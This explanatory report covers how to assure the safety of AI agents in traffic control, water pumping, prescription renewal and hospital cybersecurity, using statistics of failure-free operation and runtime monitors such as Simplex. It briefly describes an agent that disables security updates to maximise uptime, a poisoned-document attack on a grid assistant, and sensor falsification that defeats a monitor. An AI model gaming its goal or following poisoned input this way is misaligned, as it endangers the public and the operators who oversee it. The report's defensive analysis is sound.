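# AI agents in city services, health care and cybersecurity: how their safety can be assured

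## What it means for an AI agent to run a critical service

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. A critical service is one whose failure endangers lives or stops much of society, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and the networks they rely on. Agents increasingly work inside such services, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The justification needed to let an agent act there without a person approving each step depends a good deal on the task.

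An agent running traffic signals would adjust their timing as traffic changes, lengthening one green and shortening another. Signals along a main road run on a repeating cycle, and each movement through an intersection gets a window of time in it. When neighbouring intersections share a cycle length, engineers can line up the windows so that traffic flows from one to the next. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City area's regional council, describes controllers that typically switch between timing plans on a schedule. In some areas operators in a control room pick the plan, and in more advanced systems a computer decides from detector data, as an agent would. A water utility has a similar task in scheduling its pumps, since it must decide when to fill a tank based partly on the hourly price of electricity.

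In health care, one service an AI agent could run is the renewal of repeat prescriptions. This is clerical work unless something about the patient has changed. A dispensing record lists the drugs a patient has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that it may well lack last month's kidney test, a new pregnancy or the discharge note in which a hospital doctor stopped the drug. The agent has to decide from the record and the patient's own answers whether to renew, refuse or call a doctor.

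The third case is a hospital network. An alert shows signs of ransomware on a computer, and disconnecting that computer from the network would keep the infection from spreading. It would also interrupt the computer's work, which might be printing appointment letters or passing test results to intensive care. An agent with access to the network controls could disconnect the computer within seconds.

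### What makes software an agent

Machines ran pumps and signals for decades before anyone spoke of AI agents. At a pumping station, fixed automation follows a rule that an engineer wrote in advance, such as starting a pump when the tank falls below two metres. A predictive model adds a forecast, say of tomorrow morning's demand, but someone else decides how to use it. A chat assistant can explain to the operator why demand peaks at seven, but it doesn't control the pump either. An agent told to keep the tank full at the lowest cost would fetch the forecast, look up electricity prices, send a schedule to the pump controller, check the tank an hour later and revise the schedule if the level was wrong.

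Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of software that keeps large online services running, locate the difference in the path the software follows. A fixed pipeline takes the same steps for every incident, while an agent picks its next step from what the last one turned up. They count a system as agentic if it has at least two of four properties:

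- an explicit operational goal
- a lasting record of its investigation or hypotheses
- repeated choice of what to observe or which tool to use
- a decision to stop, hand over or act that rests on new evidence

A system does not need fluent language to count as an agent, so a controller that learned to time traffic signals by trial and error can qualify. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, defines agents just as broadly. It includes systems that combine several machine-learning techniques as well as those that use large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots.

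### Four levels of authority

How far an agent may act alone is separate from how capable it is. Zhao and colleagues define authority by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. By that definition, if an agent asks permission for ninety-nine actions and takes the hundredth by itself, the hundredth determines its level of authority. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation, from which the levels of driving automation later derived. Four levels are enough to separate the cases that require different evidence.

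| Authority level | Signal timing | Repeat prescription | Infected hospital computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Proposes a plan; an engineer enters it | Summarises the record; a doctor writes the renewal | Recommends isolation; an analyst carries it out |
| Act after approval | Loads the plan once an operator accepts it | Sends the renewal once a clinician signs it off | Cuts the connection once an analyst confirms |
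| Act within fixed limits | Varies green times between an engineer's minimum and maximum | Renews listed drugs at an unchanged dose; passes the rest to a doctor | Isolates office desktops alone; asks before touching a clinical server |
| Act unsupervised | Redesigns timing across the city | Decides for itself which drugs to renew or change | Isolates any machine at its own discretion |

Signal timing and pump scheduling fit most easily at the level where an agent acts within fixed limits, because engineers can write those limits down as numbers. Prescription renewal has so far started at a lower level. In the first phase of a pilot in Utah, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The sensible level for isolating computers depends on the machine. *Autonomous intelligence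 for mining productivity* (2026) describes an industrial prototype that allows for such differences by letting operators choose suggestion, approval or automatic action separately for each agent and each class of situation. Automatic action covers only reversible steps that someone authorised beforehand.

Other recent scales divide autonomy at similar points. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has levels for recommending, acting after approval and acting within set bounds, then adds one for agents that hand part of their authority to other agents. The top level of Zhao and colleagues' scale permits only pre-approved, reversible actions. Neither scale has a level for acting without preset limits, and most of the systems that researchers have evaluated have far less autonomy than that. Of the 22 language-model systems in the survey, 14 gave advice,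 six investigated with read-only access and two could make changes. Those two worked within narrow limits, and neither had been through a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation. All this evidence comes from online services, and it would hardly justify trusting agents more in a hospital ward or on a water main.

An agent that acts within set limits may still have a person watching it. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish a supervisor, who can interrupt or override the system, from a gatekeeper, who must approve an action before it happens. They would put a gatekeeper over decisions to restore or reconfigure a service and a supervisor over routine operation. They would let a system balance loads on a power grid within milliseconds with neither, since no person could react in time, but only if the design includes safeguards.

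Requiring approval for an action does not make it reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two as separate, because the designer decides who must approve an action, while the possibility of undoing it depends on the action itself and on what undoing it would require. An operator can restore last week's traffic signal plan in minutes, but nobody can take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed, whoever signed the prescription. Staff can easily reconnect a computer, but they cannot undo the hour that a ward spent without test results.

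### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Signals and pumps belong to operational technology (OT), the computers that sense and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly describe an OT network with the Purdue model, which sorts devices into levels by their distance from the physical process. In a waterworks, level 0 holds the pressure sensors and the pump motor. Level 1 holds the local controllers that switch the pump on and off. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and screens that an operator uses to watch and adjust one process. Level 3 holds the site-wide systems, including the database that stores years of readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the utility does its planning and accounts.

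In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK describe where AI is usually used in this stack. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Some modern level 1 controllers run small pre-trained models that flag anomalies or help to hold a known safe state, and models higher up look for early signs of failing equipment or forecast when it will need maintenance. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The agencies are describing common practice, not setting a rule, but they add elsewhere that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Some properties of the technology fit this pattern. Developers usually build randomness into a language model's output, the output can be plausible but false, and AI systems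 may miss the strict timing that control equipment needs.

The Purdue level at which a piece of software sits is a poor guide to its authority. A model at level 1 might be limited to flagging unusual vibrations, while an agent at level 4 with permission to send new settings down to level 2 can run the pumps from the business network. The agencies also list autonomous defence of office and OT systems among the uses at levels 4 and 5, so a security agent there may be able to disconnect equipment several levels below.

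### Where there is a safe state and where there is none

Much physical equipment has a safe state, a condition it enters when something goes wrong and in which it can do little harm. At a signalled intersection, a separate device called the conflict monitor checks for unsafe conditions such as green lights for two crossing movements. If it detects one, it overrides the controller and makes every signal head flash, according to MARC. California's rules, in Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), require an independent flasher and a manual switch at each signal, and the flashing must continue even if someone removes the controller, the monitor or both. The monitor may trigger flashing at any moment, but a scheduled change to flashing must wait for a set point in the cycle. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red on all approaches after a malfunction,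 and drivers treat flashing red as a stop sign.

A timing agent can therefore cause a jam with a bad plan, but as long as it has no access to the monitor, it cannot easily give crossing traffic a green light at the same time. Switching the agent off also causes little disruption, because the signals have a fallback, a simpler way of running the service without the agent. They return to the old plans on their old schedule. For other equipment, the safe response is harder to define. A valve on a chlorine feed should shut when control fails, while one on a cooling line may need to open. Power grids are the hardest case, because a breaker that opens protects its own line but can push the load onto others, and switching everything off cuts the power the grid is meant to supply.

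Prescription renewal has no safe fallback comparable to a traffic signal's flashing red. Refusing a renewal can leave a patient without the drug that controls their blood pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and argues that any safety analysis must weigh such harm against the risks of renewing. The estimate covers every reason for missed doses, including forgetfulness and cost, so it does not show how many lives quicker renewals would save, but it does show that refusing is not harmless. With a blood thinner such as apixaban, either decision can be dangerous, since a renewal can harm a patient who has begun to bleed and a gap in treatment can let a clot form. The closest thing to a fallback is an emergency refill. Utah allows a pharmacist to refill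 a non-controlled medicine that the patient already takes, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. This gives a doctor time to review the case but does not ensure that one will.

In cybersecurity, an action taken to protect a service can also stop it. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline still takes an hour. Attackers can move faster than that. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports research by the software company Elastic that found attackers using stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Some of the delay in taking a system offline is presumably bureaucracy, but some must be the time people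 need to find out what else will stop. An agent that acts in seconds needs that information beforehand.

The evidence that an agent is safe has to reflect these differences. For traffic signals, much of the safety question is about the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can test without understanding the agent. For a prescription agent, evaluators need to count wrong refusals as well as wrong renewals. For a security agent, they need to compare the damage from cutting off systems needlessly with the damage from infections the agent left alone.

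### Assurance, verification and validation

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, backed by evidence that others can inspect. The use must be stated because evidence that an agent can safely isolate office desktops does not show that it can safely isolate the server that holds patient records.

Engineers gather such evidence through two kinds of checks. Verification checks whether they built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was right. ASD's ACSC and its partners give an example of an agent that could pass verification but fail validation. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, because updates force a reboot. The agent would do well against its specification, but the specification was wrong because nobody wanted an unpatched machine. More testing against the same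 target would not have revealed the error.

Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on control equipment working correctly or failing harmlessly. The conflict monitor is a functional safety device that contains no AI. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, covers the general case, in which non-AI safety functions keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The OT guidance from CISA and its partners uses "safety" to mean only functional safety. Health care and network defence need a broader definition, because an agent can renew the wrong drug even when all the equipment works correctly.

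### How the sectors depend on one another

Hospitals need electricity, fuel, oxygen, water and working telecommunications, and the failure of one can bring down others, according to *Utility failures in health care toolkit summary* by ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's emergency-planning service. Sharma and Pursiainen find that failures tend to spread from electricity and communications. AI can create new ways for them to spread. *SoK*, a review of AI security risks in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a grid operator's AI assistant draws on a document an attacker has altered, recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action to a tired operator, and so puts stress on neighbouring systems. The power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 showed how health care depends on the grid. A family clinic in Lisbon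 had no electricity, internet or mobile service and sent its patients home, Euronews (2025) reported. Catalonia's public health system postponed about 500 non-urgent operations and nearly 5,000 tests, by the provisional count in Ara's *Nearly 5,000 medical tests and 500 operations postponed*. Its large hospitals continued urgent surgery using generators, which could run for 24 to 50 hours.

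## How much trouble-free operation it takes to show that an agent is safe

The most natural evidence that an agent can safely run a service is a record of running it without trouble. Simple arithmetic puts an upper limit on what such a record can prove, and for rare, severe failures that limit is surprisingly low.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent handles n separate cases, each with the same unknown probability p of ending in failure. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and they treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives:

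p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Beyond a few dozen cases this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The second row matters for Utah's prescription pilot, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals before the AI acts alone. If they find no harmful errors and the system then renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, the review would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,200 harmful errors a year, an upper limit of about 1.2%. If they find one, the limit rises to about 1.9%, or 1,900 a year. These limits assume that the doctors notice every harmful error. If they catch only half, the limit after finding none doubles to about 2.4%.

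Accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, while Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) refers to the first 250 patients. If the review covers 250 prescriptions per class, the 1.2% limit applies to each class separately. If it covers 250 patients across all 192 drugs, doctors may never see the agent handle some of the drugs.

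An agent that controls pumps or signals does not handle separate cases, so engineers count its hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of hours without a failure. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years at one site. Showing fewer than one failure in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years.

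### The case against relying on testing alone

Aviation regulators require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

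In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA started from a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that failure rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Even if developers fix each bug that testing finds and extrapolate the trend, showing that a program is safe can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this method on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% between the first fix and the sixth. If the trend held, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

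Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Software that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to process it in a test, could meet the same target after about 1.3 years of testing. A prescription agent is somewhat like this, since it could work through years of stored cases in a night. But someone must also decide whether each answer was right, which for a renewal takes a clinician, and Butler and Finelli note that this step often takes longer than running the program.

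Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has run without failure is likely to keep doing so. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the chance of another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 95% chance of running about another 53.

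The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths.

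More common events take far less driving to assess. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries. In a mailing-list exchange about their report, the computer scientist Martyn Thomas added that the cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers (Thomas 2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*). A feasible trial of a city or hospital agent can likewise measure frequent errors, such as unnecessary escalations, but not deaths, unless the agent is very dangerous.

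### Pooled hours, prior evidence and smaller consequences

One reply is to use more machines. In an online exchange in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, asked why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars. By his arithmetic, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, which has to be decided before 100,000 cars are on the road.

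Pooling operating hours across sites helps more when the target is modest. A water company with the same agent at 100 pumping stations would collect 30,000 hours in under two weeks. However, two weeks in June would not show how the agent handles frozen pipes. Because the stations all run the same model, they also share its weaknesses, and a situation that none of them has met could make them all fail on the same day.

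Another reply is that assessors always know something about a new system before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines what an assessor believed before a test with the test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design target. Of all the distributions that fit this belief, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

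Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. If an assessor were 90% confident beforehand that a prescription agent makes at most one harmful error in 10,000 renewals, the same formula would lower the limit after 250 cases without a harmful error from 1.2% to about 0.3%.

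The hard part is justifying the 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can check by conventional means, supported by simulation. There is no such evidence for a language model that renews prescriptions unless its developers build something comparable around it. Small doubts about a safety argument can also greatly increase the estimated risk, as Strigini (2025) illustrates in slides for a June workshop. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of an argument that puts the chance of a mishap at one in ten million, but thinks the chance could be one in a hundred if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong.

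Operators can also ask for a less ambitious guarantee. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed level. Each period without a mishap extends this "confidence horizon", which could justify expanding the service in stages. A growing fleet gets through the same number of miles or hours in fewer months.

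The most practical approach is to design the service so that it doesn't depend on the agent being extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and separate protection has to provide any further reliability the service needs. If the conflict monitor ensures that a traffic agent can cause only a jam, the agent needs a much shorter record of trouble-free operation than one that could cause a collision.

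This works only if the agent and its protection rarely fail together. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions of a program fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Two language models that check each other's prescriptions could likewise both make a mistake with an unusual patient. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate how well a monitor protects a car without considering that particular car.

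### Where the assumptions fail for AI agents

The 3/n limit assumes that cases are independent, future cases will be similar and the system stays the same. Strigini concedes that such assumptions are "normally wrong" but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under ideal conditions certainly fails under real ones. For an AI agent, even a record without failures therefore leaves open failure rates up to 3/n, and possibly higher ones.

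Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considers independence between demands a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the system and its surroundings effectively reset between them. An emergency shutdown system may come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent that adjusts pumps all day does not, because each decision changes the tank level it faces next. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) identifies two further problems with language-model agents: each step depends on the context built up by earlier steps, and safety layers that use the same underlying model can fail together.

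When cases are related, the effective sample size (n) can be much smaller than the number of cases. If 250 renewals came in 50 groups of five, and each group succeeded or failed as a whole, the effective n would be 50 and the limit would rise from 1.2% to 5.8%. The same problem affects repeated runs of a test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes an experiment with 9,000 responses per model, all to the same 90 prompts. This is a good way to measure how often a model's randomness produces a bad answer to those prompts, but for a claim about untested prompts, n is closer to 90.

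The count also depends on what evaluators call a failure. In that experiment, including incoherent replies raised GPT-OSS's failure rate by about six percentage points and Gemma's by almost nothing. Utah's reviewers face a similar choice about doctors' requests for more information. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that, in the pilot's five-month results, doctors wanted more information before going ahead with 9% of the renewals the AI had recommended. Some of those requests may have averted harm, and others may have been ordinary caution.

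Logs often lack the detail to settle such questions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that count a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Some errors are also hard to recognise afterwards. If a car brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Similarly, when a security agent isolates a computer, nobody sees whether the infection would have spread.

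An agent's safety record loses some of its value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely through winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this example, 1,000 trouble-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer scenarios, and further winter driving added less and less benefit. Summer evidence would count for even less in winter, because an assessor could hardly assume that winter was no more dangerous.

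Past cases don't show how often an agent will fail when attackers choose some of its inputs, as they routinely do when the agent defends a network. Suppose one ordinary request in a million triggers a certain flaw. A review of 30,000 requests would have only a 3% chance of including one, yet someone who discovered the flaw could trigger it every time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that outside testers playing the part of attackers found potential vulnerabilities in the prescription system. The office's own review concluded that safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". A clean record among typical users can support that conclusion, but it can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail when a patient tries to deceive it.

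### What a model update does to the record

An operating record applies to a particular version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test results used to support a reliability claim to come from the same version. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time without trouble.

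The old version's record may still count as evidence for the new version, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new one is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much further driving would be needed for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who was certain that the new version was no worse would require no further miles. At 99% confidence, the new version would need about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it would need about 170 million. The last figure is higher than what the old version originally needed because the calculation assumes strong design evidence only for the old version, while the case for the new one rests on the belief that it is at least as good.

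Assessors will find 99% hard to justify for a retrained language model, whose behaviour may change in cases that nobody thought to retest. A new prompt, tool or data source can also change an agent's decisions, even if the model stays the same. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns in a TechTarget report that once an AI system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received.

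Frequent updates can make even a modest target unreachable at a single site. If a vendor replaced the model every three months, an agent would run for about 2,200 hours between updates, far short of the 30,000 failure-free hours needed to show fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours. Fourteen similar sites running the same version without a failure would reach the target only about when the next version arrived. Keeping the old model would preserve the record, but it would also preserve any flaws the update was meant to fix. Evidence about separate equipment that the update doesn't touch, such as a conflict monitor, stays valid longer.

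## What can be proved: fixed limits around an unproven agent

A trial tests an agent in a sample of the situations it will meet, whereas a mathematical proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions. A proof that an agent can never overfill a tank would hold from the first day, with no need for years of trouble-free running as evidence. For most real tasks, however, nobody can write such a proof about the agent itself.

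One obstacle is that a large language model computes its output from billions of numbers set by training, and no known method can trace how those numbers will turn every possible patient history into a decision. Neural-network controllers are smaller, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that they too are hard to verify in advance, though they often work well in practice. Classical verification methods are even less suited to systems that keep learning after deployment.

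A proof also needs an exact statement of what the system must do, which better proof techniques would not provide. "The water stays below ten metres" is exact, but "renew the prescription only if the patient will benefit" is not, because nobody can define benefit in terms of the records the agent reads. AI has recently solved famous problems in mathematics, but Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must write down how an application should behave before AI can verify it.

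An agent can still break a rule that is written in its instructions. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a generative model in operations can only make proposals, which a separate set of decision rules has to govern. Engineers can then prove properties of the equipment or software that accepts or blocks those proposals.

It is possible to prove limits around an unproven agent because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. A program might sort a million names by a method too intricate to verify, yet a few lines of code can confirm that the names are in order and that none is missing. If the check fails, a slow, simple program can sort them again, so the final list will be right however badly the first program works. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to a running system, using a trusted monitor that blocks or replaces an agent's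 action before it can lead to a forbidden state.

### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system runs. Crenshaw (2008) credits a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and argues that the idea applies far more widely, to any pair of algorithms where one is safe and the other has more features.

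In a Simplex system, a capable but unproven controller does the everyday work. An AI agent could fill this role. Beside it sits a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, which may do nothing cleverer than close a valve. A monitor, also proved correct, decides which of the two is in charge:

1. The monitor reads the state of the equipment, such as the water level.
2. The agent proposes a command.
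3. The monitor works out whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over after that command.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over now.
5. Once the system is well clear of danger, the monitor can hand control back to the agent.

The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its commands. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes the benefit as isolating the unverified parts of a system. A monitor also lets engineers use a new kind of controller before verification methods catch up. Those methods have historically trailed new controllers by years or decades, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Operators have put similar safety layers around AI that controls data-centre cooling.

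The third step is the difficult one. Mehmood and colleagues explain that checking whether the next state is safe is not enough, because physical systems have inertia and may be unable to recover by the time they reach that state.

### A worked example: the tank

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres. The water can rise by at most 0.4 metres a minute, and the inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close. In the worst case, water keeps entering at the full rate until the valve is shut, so the level rises another 5 × 0.4 = 2 metres after the order to close. The monitor must therefore give that order at 8 metres, even if the agent has a good reason to keep filling the tank, such as cheap electricity for another hour.

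That limit works only if the monitor measures the water level continuously. If it takes a reading once a minute, one reading could be 7.99 metres and the next 8.39, and the water would end up at 10.39. The limit then has to be lowered by the 0.4 metres the water can rise in a minute, to 7.6 metres.

The proof is a few lines of arithmetic that do not refer to the agent, so a vendor could replace the model every three months without weakening the result. A record of trouble-free operation would lose much of its value as evidence with each replacement.

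The proof relies on the level sensor, so a false reading breaks the guarantee. If the sensor reads one metre low, the monitor signals the valve to close only when the water is at 9 metres. In the worst case, the tank starts to overflow two and a half minutes later, while the valve is still closing. If the sensor sticks at 6 metres, the monitor never signals the valve to close. An attacker who can falsify the reading could cause the same overflow without tampering with the agent or the monitor.

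Engineers can allow for errors of a known size, for example by lowering the limit from 8 metres to 7.8 if the sensor is accurate to within 0.2 metres. No limit would help if the sensor could give any reading at all, so engineers usually add a second device that works differently. This could be a float switch wired directly to the valve, where neither the agent nor the network can affect it.

The figures for the water and the valve are assumptions too. If a storm raised the inflow to 0.6 metres a minute, the level could rise 3 metres while the valve closed, and the tank would overflow. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) highlights standards such as ISO 21448, under which designers define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. Here, that could mean closing the valve early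 whenever the water rises faster than 0.4 metres a minute.

### The black-box version

Classic Simplex needs a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. Such a controller is easy to build for a tank, but Mehmood and colleagues report that there is no direct way to build one for nonlinear systems, where doubling a command does not necessarily double its effect. They report that this difficulty has kept the design from wider use. In their black-box version, both the agent and the backup controller can be unproven, because the monitor checks a complete escape plan at every step.

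The backup controller takes the agent's next command and builds a plan that starts with that command and ends in a safe state. The monitor simulates the plan or, if disturbances make the outcome uncertain, calculates every state the system could reach. If every state is acceptable, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. Otherwise it discards the plan and continues with the last one that passed.

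For the tank, the plan might be to fill for one more minute and then close the valve, which could raise the level by up to 2.4 metres. At 7.5 metres the plan passes, because the water would reach at most 9.9 metres. A minute later, at 7.9 metres, the same plan fails, because the water could reach 10.3 metres. The monitor then returns to the plan it stored a minute earlier, whose next command is to close the valve. This keeps the level at or below 9.9 metres.

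Mehmood and colleagues prove that such a system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe stored plan and the monitor accepts only plans that are safe indefinitely. At every step, the system either follows a safe plan or swaps it for another safe one. It stays safe even when a calculation is slow, because the monitor can abandon the calculation and use the stored plan.

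A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem but would be useless. A second theorem therefore gives the conditions under which the agent keeps full control. Its commands must always leave a way back to safety, and the backup controller and monitor must detect that way whenever it exists. In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft had to cross a circle. Neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the monitor all the aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern similar to a roundabout.

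Both versions need a safe fallback. In Mehmood and colleagues' examples, a car can pull over and stop, a drone can land, and a group of aircraft can fly in separate circles until a person steps in.

### Shields and control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the agent completely, while other designs, such as safety shields, correct only the unsafe command. A shield suits an agent that chooses from a list of actions, such as which traffic movement gets the next green light. Engineers work out in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the shield either removes unsafe actions from the list or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. At a crossing, a shield could stop an agent from ending the pedestrian phase while people may still be in the road.

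For quantities that vary smoothly, such as flow or speed, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes filters that modify the command gradually instead of switching to a backup. One way to build such a filter is with a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the forbidden region. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

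dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains. The permitted rate halves when half the margin is gone and falls to zero when none is left, so the system cannot cross the edge.

In the tank, h is the distance from the water to the rim. If α is 0.2 per minute, then at 8 metres, with 2 metres left, the filter lets the water rise at up to 0.4 metres a minute. The water can't rise faster than that anyway, so the filter does nothing below this level. At 9 metres the limit is 0.2 metres a minute, and at 9.5 metres it is 0.1. The agent can therefore keep filling the tank above 8 metres, though ever more slowly, whereas a Simplex monitor would have shut the valve.

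The condition protects the tank only if the equipment can meet it. A valve that reduces the flow evenly over its five minutes is just fast enough for these figures. If the valve took ten minutes, α would have to be at most 0.1, and the filter would need to start slowing the flow at 6 metres. The filter also relies on the same level sensor as before, so a false reading would make it fail in the same way.

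### A limit in everyday use

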